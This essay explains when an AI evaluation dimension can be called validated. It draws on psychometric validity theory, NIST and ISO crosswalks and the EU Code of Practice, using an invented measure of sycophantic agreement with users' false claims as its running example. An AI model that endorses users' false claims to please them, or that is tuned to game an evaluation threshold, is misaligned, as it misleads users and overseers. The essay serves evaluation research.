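# When an AI evaluation dimension can be called validated: evidence from benchmarks, human annotation, error analysis and external review

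## What an evaluation dimension is and what validating it means

An evaluation dimension is a named behaviour or property that a test's makers intend to score in an AI system. Common examples are flattery, refusal of harmful requests, factual accuracy and reasoning. Developers report scores on such dimensions when they release a system, and researchers use them to compare systems. The scores also have legal weight. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. It therefore matters whether a published score measures the behaviour that readers take the dimension's name to mean.

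Psychologists and educational researchers have argued over the same question for about a century, because they can't observe anxiety or reasoning ability directly either. They call the behaviour or property itself the construct, to distinguish it from the score that represents it. Most of the vocabulary for validating AI evaluations, and several of the disagreements, come from their work.

### From a behaviour to a claim

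An invented example, "unwarranted agreement", illustrates the parts of an evaluation dimension. Unwarranted agreement is the share of an AI system's replies that endorse a user's false claim.

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how often a system goes along with a user who is wrong. The evaluator writes test items to elicit this behaviour, such as 400 messages that each contain a false claim. In one of them, the user writes that lightning never strikes the same place twice and asks whether a tree it has already hit is a safe shelter. The system under test produces one output for each message, and a scorer turns each output into a verdict. Scorers can be rules, classifiers, people or language models, and a language model used this way is called a judge. In this example, a judge takes each message and reply as input and labels whether the reply endorses the false claim. If it labels 120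 of the 400 replies as endorsements, the score is 30%. The evaluator then makes a claim based on the score, for instance that the system tends to tell users what they want to hear.

Things can go wrong at any of these points. The messages may all concern trivia when the evaluator cares about medicine and money. The judge may misread replies. The claim may go well beyond anything the score can support, which is the problem Salaudeen and colleagues examine most closely. They distinguish between a measurement, an evaluation and a claim. The measurement is a value, such as 15 of 20 Mathematical Olympiad problems solved. The evaluation is an interpretation of that value in context, such as proficiency in competition algebra. The claim is a broader conclusion, such as human-level mathematical reasoning. Everyone can accept the score of 15 out of 20 and still have good reason to reject the claim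 of human-level reasoning.

### Validity and validation

The two words have standard definitions from different traditions, and the definitions do not coincide.

For tests of people, the usual reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published it jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. It defines validity as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". Shepard (2016), an education researcher who defends this wording, stresses that it joins interpretation and use in a single idea, so one cannot settle what a score means before asking what it is good for. For example, a 30% score for unwarranted agreement might be sound enough for choosing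 between two drafts of the same system, but far too weak for assuring a hospital that the system will correct its patients' mistakes.

Engineers and chemists define validation as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that something meets "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". The definition comes from ISO 9000:2015, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary of quality management. The entry *validation* (2024) in Electropedia, an online vocabulary of electrical and electronic terms, reproduces it, and IUPAC's *validation*, an entry in the international chemists' union's terminology, uses the same wording.

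Both definitions refer to an intended use. In the *Standards*, validity is a matter of degree and belongs to an interpretation of scores. Under the ISO definition, the evidence either confirms that requirements have been met or fails to, and IUPAC adds that "validated" names the corresponding status. The result therefore depends heavily on who wrote the requirements. If a developer requires only that the judge match human labels on 90% of a sample, a match of 91% meets the requirement. It remains open whether the 400 messages resemble anything that users write, and whether the human labellers had the right behaviour in mind.

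IUPAC also accepts the review of documents as a source of objective evidence. A documented match between a dimension and the terms of a published standard could therefore satisfy a requirement about documentation without establishing what the scores mean. IUPAC notes a stricter definition in the international vocabulary of metrology, under which something counts as validation only if the specified requirements are adequate for the intended use. Under that definition, the developer would also have to defend the choice of 90% agreement as a requirement, which would make the two traditions much more similar.

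### Why a reliable score can be wrong

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repetitions, raters or items, whether or not the scores are right. It is easy to demonstrate for an automated scorer, so it is tempting to present it as validation.

Suppose the judge catches every reply that endorses the user's false claim, but only 40 of the 120 replies it marks actually do so. The other 80 open with a courtesy ("I can see why people think that") and then correct the mistake, but the judge misclassifies the courtesy as agreement. The judge marks the same 120 when it is run again on the same replies the next day, so its score of 30% is perfectly repeatable even though the true share is 10%.

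The error also distorts comparisons between systems. If a blunter system endorses 60 of the 400 false claims and never opens with a courtesy, the judge correctly scores it at 15%. That is half the polite system's measured rate of unwarranted agreement, but 1.5 times its true rate. More runs would not reveal the problem, and neither would a second judge that makes the same error. Human labellers can also agree on a wrong label.

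High consistency may even count against an interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the classic treatment of construct validity, that whether high correlation among test items is favorable evidence depends on whether the theory of the trait calls for it, and that the same is true of stability over time. If unwarranted agreement is a tendency to yield to users, one would expect it to rise when the user insists or claims expertise. A score that stayed at 30% whatever the user did would be a reason to doubt that the judge was detecting yielding at all.

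### One score, several interpretations

On the view behind the *Standards*, the phrase "a validated test" is loose. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People can draw many inferences from a single test, some sound and others unsound.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. That figure and a description of the study are enough if X is only used to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat at bad marks. They suppose further findings in which X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class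 or vocational aims. The last result makes the ambition explanation hard to defend.

The 30% figure can also be interpreted in several ways. It could mean that the judge marked 30% of these replies, which is true by inspection. It could mean that the system endorses false claims in about 30% of messages of this kind, which the courteous replies have already shown to be wrong. Or it could mean that the system values pleasing its users over being accurate, but a system may also endorse a false claim because it does not know the claim is false. Evidence for one of these interpretations does little to support the others, so "the unwarranted-agreement test is valid" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the interpretation and the intended use.

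### Three accounts of validity

Theorists agree that evidence must connect a score to the construct it is meant to measure, but they disagree about what that connection is. An evaluator's view of the connection determines which studies they should run.

For Cronbach and Meehl, to say what something is means to state the laws in which it occurs. They called a system of such laws a nomological network. The laws may relate observable quantities to each other, constructs to observables, or constructs to other constructs, and they may be merely statistical. At least some must lead to predictions that observation can check. An evaluator of unwarranted agreement would therefore write down in advance what should be true if the score reflects yielding to users. Scores should rise when users sound sure of themselves. Systems with high scores should also abandon correct answers more readily when a user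 objects. Scores should depend little on how many of the same facts a system gets wrong when asked neutrally, because ignorance is a different construct. Results that match the first two predictions would be convergent evidence, and results that match the third would be discriminant evidence.

The same correlations also allow a rough estimate, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl used the example of a supposed test of creativity, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of its reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with performance on a practical puzzle that demands some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share, which seems to lie between 36% and 84%.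 One or two correlations can establish only a wide range like this. If neutral factual errors replace arithmetic knowledge, the same calculation puts an upper limit on how much of the difference between systems could be due to yielding.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl allowed evaluators to revise the network as long as they tested the revision on new data. They also argued that the measure used to check a test is not automatically better than the test. People once judged thermometers against the feeling of heat, and later came to trust the thermometer more. Human labels for unwarranted agreement are likewise not automatically better than a judge's scores, although the judge would need a record of successful predictions before evaluators could trust it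 over the labels.

Schimmack observes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in psychology, few researchers quantify construct validity with such networks, and concludes that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Samuel Messick, starting in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted the question of validity from the construct to the inferences people draw from scores. In Kane's version, set out in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the evaluator first lays out every step in the argument from a test response to the intended interpretation or decision, with the assumption behind each, and then examines whether the steps hold.

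Four kinds of inference usually need attention. For unwarranted agreement, the scoring inference is that the judge's verdict on each reply is right, and the courteous replies are counterexamples. The generalisation inference is that the result on the 400 messages holds for the whole range of messages they represent. The extrapolation inference is that it also holds in real conversations, which are longer and may include a false claim mentioned only in passing. The fourth inference is a decision rule, for example that a company will release the system if the score falls below 5%, and someone has to justify that threshold. The rule's consequences also matter, because a team that trains its system to get under the threshold may produce one that contradicts users who are right.

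In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They therefore want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores, and they do not accept relations with other attributes as a substitute.

For the invented dimension, this would mean finding something in the system that disposes it to yield to users, and showing that changing it changes the score. A researcher might identify a pattern of internal activity, suppress it, and check that the system endorses false claims less often while its factual knowledge stays the same. A simpler experiment would ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's false claim attached. If the system goes wrong only in the second case, the user's claim caused the error, which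 is good evidence that ignorance doesn't explain it. But this experiment doesn't show whether the effect comes from one lasting disposition or several unrelated habits.

Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011) later argued in *The end of construct validity* that absurdities follow from the rival view, that validity belongs to interpretations and reflects the strength of the evidence for them. Under that view, the interpretation "this test measures nothing" could have high construct validity. Scores that early chemists read as amounts of phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, would have been valid until the theory fell and invalid afterwards. The paper treats this change as a reason to make validity a property of the instrument.

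The phlogiston case shows that a claim can have strong support at a given time but be false. Evaluators, however, can only report based on the evidence available so far. They can agree with Borsboom that whether a score measures yielding is a fact about the system, while reporting the state of the evidence as of a given date.

### The dispute over language models

Researchers are now debating which account suits AI systems. Freiesleben (2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He examines the practice of crediting large language models (LLMs) with capabilities such as reasoning or theory of mind because they do well on benchmarks. Readers understand these terms as they would for a person, and expect the model to have related abilities too.

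Freiesleben objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. Research on the internal workings of models might identify such an attribute, but he judges its results fragmentary so far and mostly limited to narrow matters such as a particular place or addition. A defender of the causal account could reply that nobody should then speak of measuring reasoning in models, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because the vocabulary helps people describe and predict what models do. He also argues that Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what the construct is. Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically require a network.

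Freiesleben recommends a four-step procedure. First, researchers draw up the network. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-tested account of human abilities that divides reasoning into narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and sets out its expected relations to other abilities. Second, they build a benchmark for each task and check that its items represent the task, that its results match those of independent benchmarks of the same task, and that it predicts any practical outcome it is meant to stand in for. Third, they combine the task scores into a capability score and compare it across many models with scores for other capabilities. Reasoning should correlate with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Fourth, where the data do not fit the network, they revise either the network or the benchmark. He would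 usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still a young craft.

Borsboom objects that psychological networks are too thin to single out any one construct. Freiesleben replies that they are thin because it is difficult to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas running many benchmarks on one model is easy. Borsboom also objects that correlations of any size are not enough. Freiesleben partly concedes this, but argues that if a causal structure exists, correlations should appear among its consequences, so agreement between network and data is at least a necessary condition.

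His case is strongest for broad capabilities for which a mature human theory already exists, though even there he grants that a theory of human cognition may not carry over to models. It is weaker for unwarranted agreement, because it is hard to name a theory of yielding that is nearly as well tested as the one he uses for reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues say the field generally lacks an explicit network for AI constructs. Yielding to a user is also much narrower than reasoning, so the search for an internal cause looks less hopeless than in his examples.

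Evaluators do not have to wait for theorists to settle this. Freiesleben cites both Kane and Hood's *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (2009) as support for treating the three approaches as complementary, which seems right for practical work. Kane's chain of inferences shows where evidence is missing, a network supplies predictions for the step from score to construct, and experiments on causes can rule out rival explanations that correlations do not.

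### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a score can be usable before anyone has completed a research programme to validate it. A measurement that can't support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one, and a claim needs more evidence the further its subject is from what the evaluator measured.

The first step in their procedure is to decide whether the claim concerns a criterion, which is directly observable, or a construct. If it concerns a criterion, the next step is to check whether the evaluator measured that criterion or a different one. Every claim requires evidence that the items cover the relevant content and that the results hold in the setting the claim is about. Which other evidence matters most depends on the claim, as it does here for unwarranted agreement.

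| Claim | What the claim is about | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The system endorses false claims in about 30% of messages like these | The quantity the evaluator set out to measure | The messages cover the range that "like these" implies |
| On a bank's helpline, the system will often leave customers' mistakes uncorrected | A different observable quantity | Scores predict the rate found in helpline conversations |
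| The same claim, before any helpline conversations exist | A different observable quantity, reached through a supposed tendency to yield | The score reflects yielding, and yielding leads to uncorrected mistakes |
| The system puts pleasing users above accuracy | A construct | Items hang together as the theory expects; convergent and discriminant evidence; a network |

The helpline claim in the second row can be supported without an agreed theory of yielding, but the claim in the last row cannot. If scores reliably predict uncorrected mistakes, a bank may use them for that purpose even if theorists still disagree about yielding.

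For the claim in the top row, Salaudeen and colleagues would regard criterion and construct validity as trivially satisfied, because the evaluator directly measures what the claim is about. Their example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, where an answer key settles whether each response is correct. Unwarranted agreement has no answer key, so a judge has to score the replies. In the earlier example, the judge's mistakes turned a rate of 10% into a score of 30%, so even the most modest claim in the table needs evidence about those mistakes.

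## What a mapping to standards shows and what it leaves open

A developer can defend an evaluation dimension without any information about the judge's mistakes, by showing that the dimension matches a term or requirement in a published standard. Unwarranted agreement, for example, might match a requirement that AI systems be reliable. Convergence with standards is a documented match of this kind. People usually record it in a crosswalk, a table that pairs the elements of one document with those of another. Readers can easily mistake a crosswalk full of official clause numbers for validation, although validating a dimension takes quite different work.

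### How a crosswalk is made

Many crosswalks refer to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023. It sets out desired outcomes under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each divided into numbered categories and subcategories. It also describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, beginning with "valid and reliable".

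In October 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between the AI RMF and AI Verify, a Singaporean framework for testing AI systems. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, a guide by the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, describes the method. The agencies listed the AI RMF's categories and subcategories in the first column and, beside each, the AI Verify principles, criteria and processes that contribute to the same outcome. The comparison goes down to individual processes, and the matches are not one-to-one. For example, accountability process 9.1.1 appears beside both Govern 4 and Govern 5.

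AI Verify also includes technical tests, which are algorithms that measure properties such as robustness and fairness. The agencies did not map these because the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to pair them with. FPF adds that organisations can still use the tests to pursue AI RMF outcomes. For instance, the fairness tests cover metrics that NIST suggests under MEASURE 2.11. But the crosswalk itself pairs descriptions of outcomes with descriptions of processes, and leaves out the part of AI Verify that produces measurements.

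Evaluators can draw up the same kind of table for single dimensions. Glama's *TEVV Crosswalk* (2026), a draft posted on a software directory, covers a tool that helps language models answer questions about US census data. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.) The project scores answers on dimensions such as accuracy of the figures, completeness and communication of uncertainty. The table matches each dimension to one or more AI RMF characteristics and to terms from a US federal data quality framework, with a short rationale. For example, it matches accuracy of the figures to "valid and reliable" because the system should produce correct outputs under expected conditions.

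A row for unwarranted agreement, filled in the same way, could read as follows.

| Dimension | AI RMF element | Reason for the match | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted agreement: the share of replies that endorse a user's false claim | The characteristic "valid and reliable"; subcategory MEASURE 2.5, under which developers demonstrate that a system has this characteristic | A system that endorses false claims gives wrong answers under ordinary conditions of use | Wrong answers to users who made no false claim; how far results hold beyond the 400 messages |

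NIST keeps a public list of crosswalks to the AI RMF, and its *Crosswalk Documents* gives three conditions for inclusion. A crosswalk must map elements of the AI RMF to a resource that anyone can use online for free, reflect the contents of the AI RMF accurately, and not advertise a product or service. NIST staff review each submission against these conditions before posting it.

None of the conditions concerns measured performance. The accuracy condition covers only how the crosswalk represents the AI RMF, not how it represents the other resource. NIST also states that a listing implies neither its endorsement of the other resource nor full coverage of either one. It similarly states that including a metric in its Metrology Center, a collection that links metrics and tools to the AI RMF characteristics, is not an "endorsement, validation, or determination of suitability".

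### Why the row is not evidence about the scorer

The evaluator could complete the row for unwarranted agreement using only a definition of the dimension and a copy of the AI RMF, without having a system reply to any of the 400 messages or a judge label a reply.

Suppose the evaluator replaces the judge with a program that ignores the replies and marks each one as an endorsement with a probability of 0.3. Over 400 replies, it would mark 120 on average, and between 102 and 138 in about 95% of runs. It would report roughly 30% for the polite system from the earlier example, whose true rate is 10%, for the blunter system, whose true rate is 15%, and for a system that never endorses a false claim. Every cell of the row would still be correct, because none depends on what the scorer did.

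The same argument can be put in terms of probability. An observation favours one hypothesis over a rival only to the extent that the hypothesis makes the observation more likely than the rival does. Here the observation is a completed row, and the hypotheses are that the scorer works and that it is random:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(row | scorer works) ÷ P(row | scorer is random)

The evaluator can complete the row equally well in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds do not change. Adding more rows does not help, because each also contributes a factor of 1.

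The census crosswalk shows the same thing with real scores. One of its measures, auditability, is the share of claims in an answer that a third party could trace to a specific table, year and place. According to Glama, the share was 21.8% for a plain language model, 6.2% for a version that retrieves reference documents, and 29.5% for a version with curated expert guidance. The table matches auditability to the characteristic "accountable and transparent" on the grounds that mechanisms exist to attribute and verify claims. The match is the same for the version at 6.2% as for the version at 29.5%, and correctly so, because it records only which characteristic the measure is about.

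The project also plans a separate stage in which domain experts check the quality of the answers. The crosswalk pairs the protocol for that stage with "valid and reliable" but includes no results from it. A count of matched rows would include this one even if the experts had not checked any answers.

A published crosswalk is some evidence that a scorer works, because a crosswalk takes care to produce and careful teams tend to build better scorers. If 60% of teams with a working scorer publish a crosswalk and only 40% of teams with a faulty scorer do, then seeing one multiplies the odds that the scorer works by 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. But this is evidence about the team, and once customers expect a crosswalk from every supplier, careless teams will publish them too and the ratio will fall back towards 1. Anyone who can examine the judge's verdicts directly has much less use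 for this evidence.

### What a mapping can contribute

The most practical reason to make a crosswalk is that it can expose missing content. The census crosswalk lists the AI RMF characteristics that the evaluation does not address, with a reason for each. The reason given for omitting "safe", for example, is that errors in the tool's answers may mislead users but do not create a physical safety risk. A reader might disagree, perhaps because a county could use a wrong population figure to plan its ambulance service. Without the crosswalk, the reader might not have known that the team had considered safety and decided to leave it out.

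For unwarranted agreement, the evaluator might check the test against MEASURE 2.3 of the AI RMF, under which developers demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment. If all 400 messages are single questions and customers will hold long conversations with the system, the evaluator has found a gap. New items that fill the gap would improve the test, but the evaluator would still have to show that they represent real conversations. The AI RMF is far too general to establish which false claims a bank's customers are likely to make.

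A mapping can also supply shared vocabulary. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a contractor report for NIST, lists agreement on concepts and terminology among the purposes of AI standards. Such agreement is needed. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, notes that people in AI use "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in ways that conflict with each other and with usage in other fields.

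Very broad shared terms can also hide differences. In the census crosswalk, "valid and reliable" is the match for both accuracy and completeness. It is also a match for seven of the eight features of the evaluation's design, including the order in which judges see the answers and the choice of statistical tests. Two suppliers could each match a dimension to "valid and reliable" even if one counts false statements and the other counts failures to answer. A buyer who compared their scores because they share the term would be comparing different constructs.

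A mapping can show that a dimension matters to people other than its makers. Lane quotes a definition from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". If a committee of companies, public bodies and researchers has agreed that AI systems should give reliable answers, an evaluator has some justification for spending money on measuring unwarranted agreement. The AI RMF is a voluntary framework, not a consensus standard in this sense, but it can also help make that case. This justification supports a step near the end of Kane's chain of inferences, where someone decides what to do about a score, but not the first step, from a reply to the judge's verdict.

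### When several frameworks count as one

A developer may map a dimension to several frameworks and present their agreement as corroboration. This agreement adds less if the people who wrote the frameworks did not reach their views independently, and in AI governance they often work together.

The Singapore crosswalk is one example. The two agencies developed it jointly, and according to industry insiders cited by FPF, they began cooperating while NIST was still organising public working groups for the AI RMF. AI Verify itself refers to 11 principles that were already internationally accepted. NIST's outline for a testing standard is a clearer example. Its definitions of verification and validation come from ISO 9000, and NIST intends to align the rest as closely as possible with existing ISO/IEC definitions. NIST will then submit the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the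 United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If the subcommittee adopts the text, ISO, NIST and the new ISO/IEC standard will agree on what validation means because all three will use the ISO 9000 definition.

Agreement between two frameworks is weaker evidence that a concern matters if one borrowed from the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a framework is four times as likely to include a concern that matters to the people affected as one that does not. Finding a concern in one framework then multiplies the odds that it matters by 4. Finding it in a second, independently written framework multiplies them by 4 again, for a combined factor of 16. If the concern was copied from the first framework into the second, the second adds no evidence and the factor stays at 4. Partial borrowing gives a factor between 4 and 16.

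The alignment is deliberate, and it makes it easier to comply with several frameworks, but it cannot serve as independent confirmation. Even where frameworks are independent, the factor of 16 applies to whether the behaviour matters. It is not convergent evidence, which comes from scores.

### What different standards require

Conforming to a standard differs from mapping to it, because an organisation has to do what the standard requires and be able to prove it. Whether that proof includes evidence about a scorer depends on the requirement. A useful test is whether an organisation could still meet the requirement if the random program replaced the judge.

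ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks, monitor its performance, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. It must also choose monitoring methods that give valid results, but the standard does not set how accurate a judge of unwarranted agreement must be. An auditor could therefore find a well-run management system in a company whose judge performs no better than chance, unless the company's procedures included a check of the judge. A certificate is good evidence of how the company is run, but evidence about the judge would have to come from the records of such a check.

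The AI RMF comes closer to the measurement itself, but MEASURE 2.5 concerns the system under test. As reproduced by myctrl.tools, an online catalogue of controls, it begins, "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable." A developer might offer a low score for unwarranted agreement as that demonstration. The value of the score depends on the judge that assigned it, but the subcategory does not mention checking the judge. NIST's profile for generative AI, in the same catalogue, includes a warning under MEASURE 2.5 against extrapolating a system's performance from narrow and unsystematic assessments. That warning would apply to a developer who tested 400 messages about trivia and made a claim about medical advice.

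MEASURE 2.13 does cover metrics: organisations following it evaluate and document the effectiveness of the metrics and processes they used for testing. The commentary in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.13* explains that metrics can be gamed or oversimplified, and that they may reflect "factors unrelated to the target function". The judge that mistook courtesy for agreement had the last of these faults. An organisation that follows MEASURE 2.13 properly should therefore have data on how often its judge is wrong. But the subcategory sets no pass mark. A team that tested the random program, found it useless and wrote this down would have evaluated and documented its effectiveness. Readers therefore need to see the result, not just a statement that the team followed MEASURE 2.13.

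In the text reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, MAP 2.3 also lists construct validation among the considerations that organisations identify and document. Elsewhere NIST calls the assessment of construct validity a critical step in AI evaluation. So a developer who presents a mapping to the AI RMF as validation is claiming more for the framework than NIST does. It is also useful to record which version a crosswalk refers to, because NIST's *Measure*, part of its online companion to the framework, carries a notice that AI RMF 1.0 is being updated.

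ISO/IEC 17025 goes further. It is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, and under it a laboratory must validate any method that it has developed itself, as well as any standard method that it has modified or uses outside the intended scope. The standard lists techniques for doing so, and most of them have a plausible counterpart for the judge of unwarranted agreement:

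- The laboratory can estimate a method's bias and precision with reference materials. For the judge, the nearest equivalent is a set of replies that people have carefully labelled.
- It can vary the conditions and see whether the results hold. An evaluator could reword the judge's instructions or shuffle the order of the replies.
- It can compare the results with those of another validated method, or with those of other laboratories. This is harder for a new dimension, because there may be no validated method to compare with.

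The laboratory must record the requirements, the method's performance and the results, and state whether the method is fit for its intended use. The random program would fail any sensible version of this exercise, because its verdicts would be unrelated to the labels. Conformity with ISO/IEC 17025 therefore includes validation evidence, if the laboratory shows the data. However, accreditation covers particular methods, so accreditation for a method of testing software speed is not evidence about the laboratory's judge of unwarranted agreement. The result also depends on who set the requirements, as with any validation in the ISO sense.

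The European Union included a similar expectation in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and providers can use the code to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. Signatories commit to evaluating these models with high scientific and technical rigour, which under the code means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate in the evaluation setting, and external validity means that they can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside it. Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

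The random program would meet the last of these commitments, because with a fixed starting value for its random numbers it would mark the same replies every time. It would fail on internal validity, because its 30% is wrong even for the 400 replies it scored. A provider that honours the code should therefore be able to produce evidence about its scorers. However, these commitments cover evaluations of systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model, so a provider that signs the code promises nothing about its score for unwarranted agreement unless it uses that score to assess such a risk.

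### NIST's drafts on evaluation

NIST is also preparing documents specifically on evaluation, but none is a finished standard. The outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) belongs to its Zero Drafts project, in which NIST writes a preliminary text and hands it to standards organisations to develop further. When NIST updated the project's page on 30 July 2026, the TEVV draft was still an outline, while a companion draft on documentation had just reached its first full public version. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, reports in the 2026 slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that staff are turning the outlines and the feedback on them into concrete text, and that NIST submits a text to a standards body only after completing a full draft.

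The outline calls for definitions of validity and reliability as properties of an evaluation approach, and possibly a definition of measurement error. That would give evaluators a standard term for what a crosswalk leaves open. But NIST does not plan to prescribe particular methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. An organisation that conforms to the eventual standard may be able to show that it considered validity systematically, without having to reach any particular level of accuracy.

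On 7 August 2026 the agency released a second document, NIST AI 200-2, as an initial public draft, and the comment period closed on 6 October. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for developing assessments that suit an organisation's own objectives. The organisation first articulates and organises its objectives, then defines and constructs the assessment, applies it and measures, and finally synthesises and interrogates the results. It tests the AI system with "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. The framework has no fixed list of tests that every system must pass. A separate NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that consistent practices to support valid evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

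In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Larry Marks (2026), a consultant on governance and risk, welcomes the lack of a fixed list. He writes that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He bases this on his career in technology risk, not on a study, but a crosswalk is clearly open to the same misuse. He advises asking what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results and what it did not test. For unwarranted agreement, the answers depend on which replies count as endorsing a false claim, and the row in the crosswalk presupposed that definition.

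## Define the behaviour and check that the test items represent it

So far, unwarranted agreement has meant a reply that endorses a user's false claim. That definition doesn't settle how to count many ordinary replies, such as those that accept half of what the user said or give safe advice without mentioning the mistake. Unless the evaluator sets a rule for such replies, their classification will depend on the judge, which has to put every reply in one category or the other. The 400 test messages also need checking, because they have to represent a much larger range of things users might write, and each has to contain a claim that really is false.

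### Four levels between an idea and a score

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to organise these decisions. It adapts a framework that Adcock and Collier published in 2001 for the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. The framework's four levels are the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements.

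The background concept is everything that people might mean by a term. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups, which at this level includes every social group and every idea of what is demeaning. The background concept for unwarranted agreement might include endorsing a false claim, praising a hopeless business plan, dropping a correct answer when the user objects and echoing the user's political opinions. Researchers often call the whole cluster "sycophancy".

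The systematized concept is an explicit definition that narrows the cluster and ties it to something observable. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues choose particular groups, such as women and people over 40, and then look in fields like sociolinguistics for patterns that mark such text, for instance equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output. The sum of the counts is the amount of demeaning text. For unwarranted agreement, two yes-or-no indicators per reply would be enough to start with:

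- Endorsement: the reply states that the user's false claim is true, or takes it for granted.
- Correction: the reply states that the claim is false, or gives the correct fact.

The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials that produce values for the indicators. Here they include the judge and its instructions, any guidelines for human labellers, and the rule that turns 400 verdicts into a percentage. The measurements are the values, including the individual verdicts and the 30%.

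To get replies to score, an evaluator also has to specify a population of messages and a method of sampling from it. Wallach and colleagues point out that these choices are traditionally not part of the four levels, because social scientists often start from an existing dataset. Evaluators of AI systems usually have to create one.

The framework's main practical benefit is that it separates arguments about the definition from arguments about the instruments. The judge that scored courtesy as agreement was a faulty instrument. Everyone could accept that a courteous correction is not an endorsement, so the evaluator could try to fix the problem by adding counterexamples to the judge's instructions. But improving the judge cannot settle whether partial concessions count if the definition leaves that undecided.

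Wallach and colleagues also argue that an explicit definition lets more people take part. For example, a bank's complaints staff may have no opinion on how to instruct a judge, but they know which misunderstandings cost customers money. Wallach and colleagues argue from worked examples and do not compare teams that used the framework with teams that did not. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could check an instrument against an unwritten definition.

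### Ruling on borderline replies

The table lists five possible replies to the user who thinks a tree already struck by lightning is a safe shelter, and shows whether each counts as unwarranted agreement under two definitions. A reply counts under the first definition if it endorses the claim, and under the second if it leaves the mistake uncorrected.

| Reply | Endorses the claim? | Leaves the mistake uncorrected? |
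|---|---|---|
| "Yes, lightning won't hit it again, so you'll be safe there." | Yes | Yes |
| "I can see why people think that, but lightning can hit the same spot many times. Keep away from trees." | No | No |
| "You're right that a second strike is unlikely, but no tree is a safe shelter." | Needs a ruling | Yes |
| "Don't shelter under trees in a storm. Go indoors." | No | Yes |
| "Lightning can strike twice, but this tree has had its turn, so you should be fine." | Yes | Needs a ruling |

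These rulings can change which system looks better. Suppose readers correctly classify the polite system's 400 replies and find 40 plain endorsements, 24 partial concessions, 36 replies that give sound advice without mentioning the claim, and 300 corrections. The rate is 10% if only plain endorsements count, 16% if partial concessions count too, and 25% if ignoring the claim also counts. Suppose the blunter system endorses 60 false claims and corrects all the others, so its rate is 15% on any of these definitions. It is worse than the polite system on the first definition and better on the other two.

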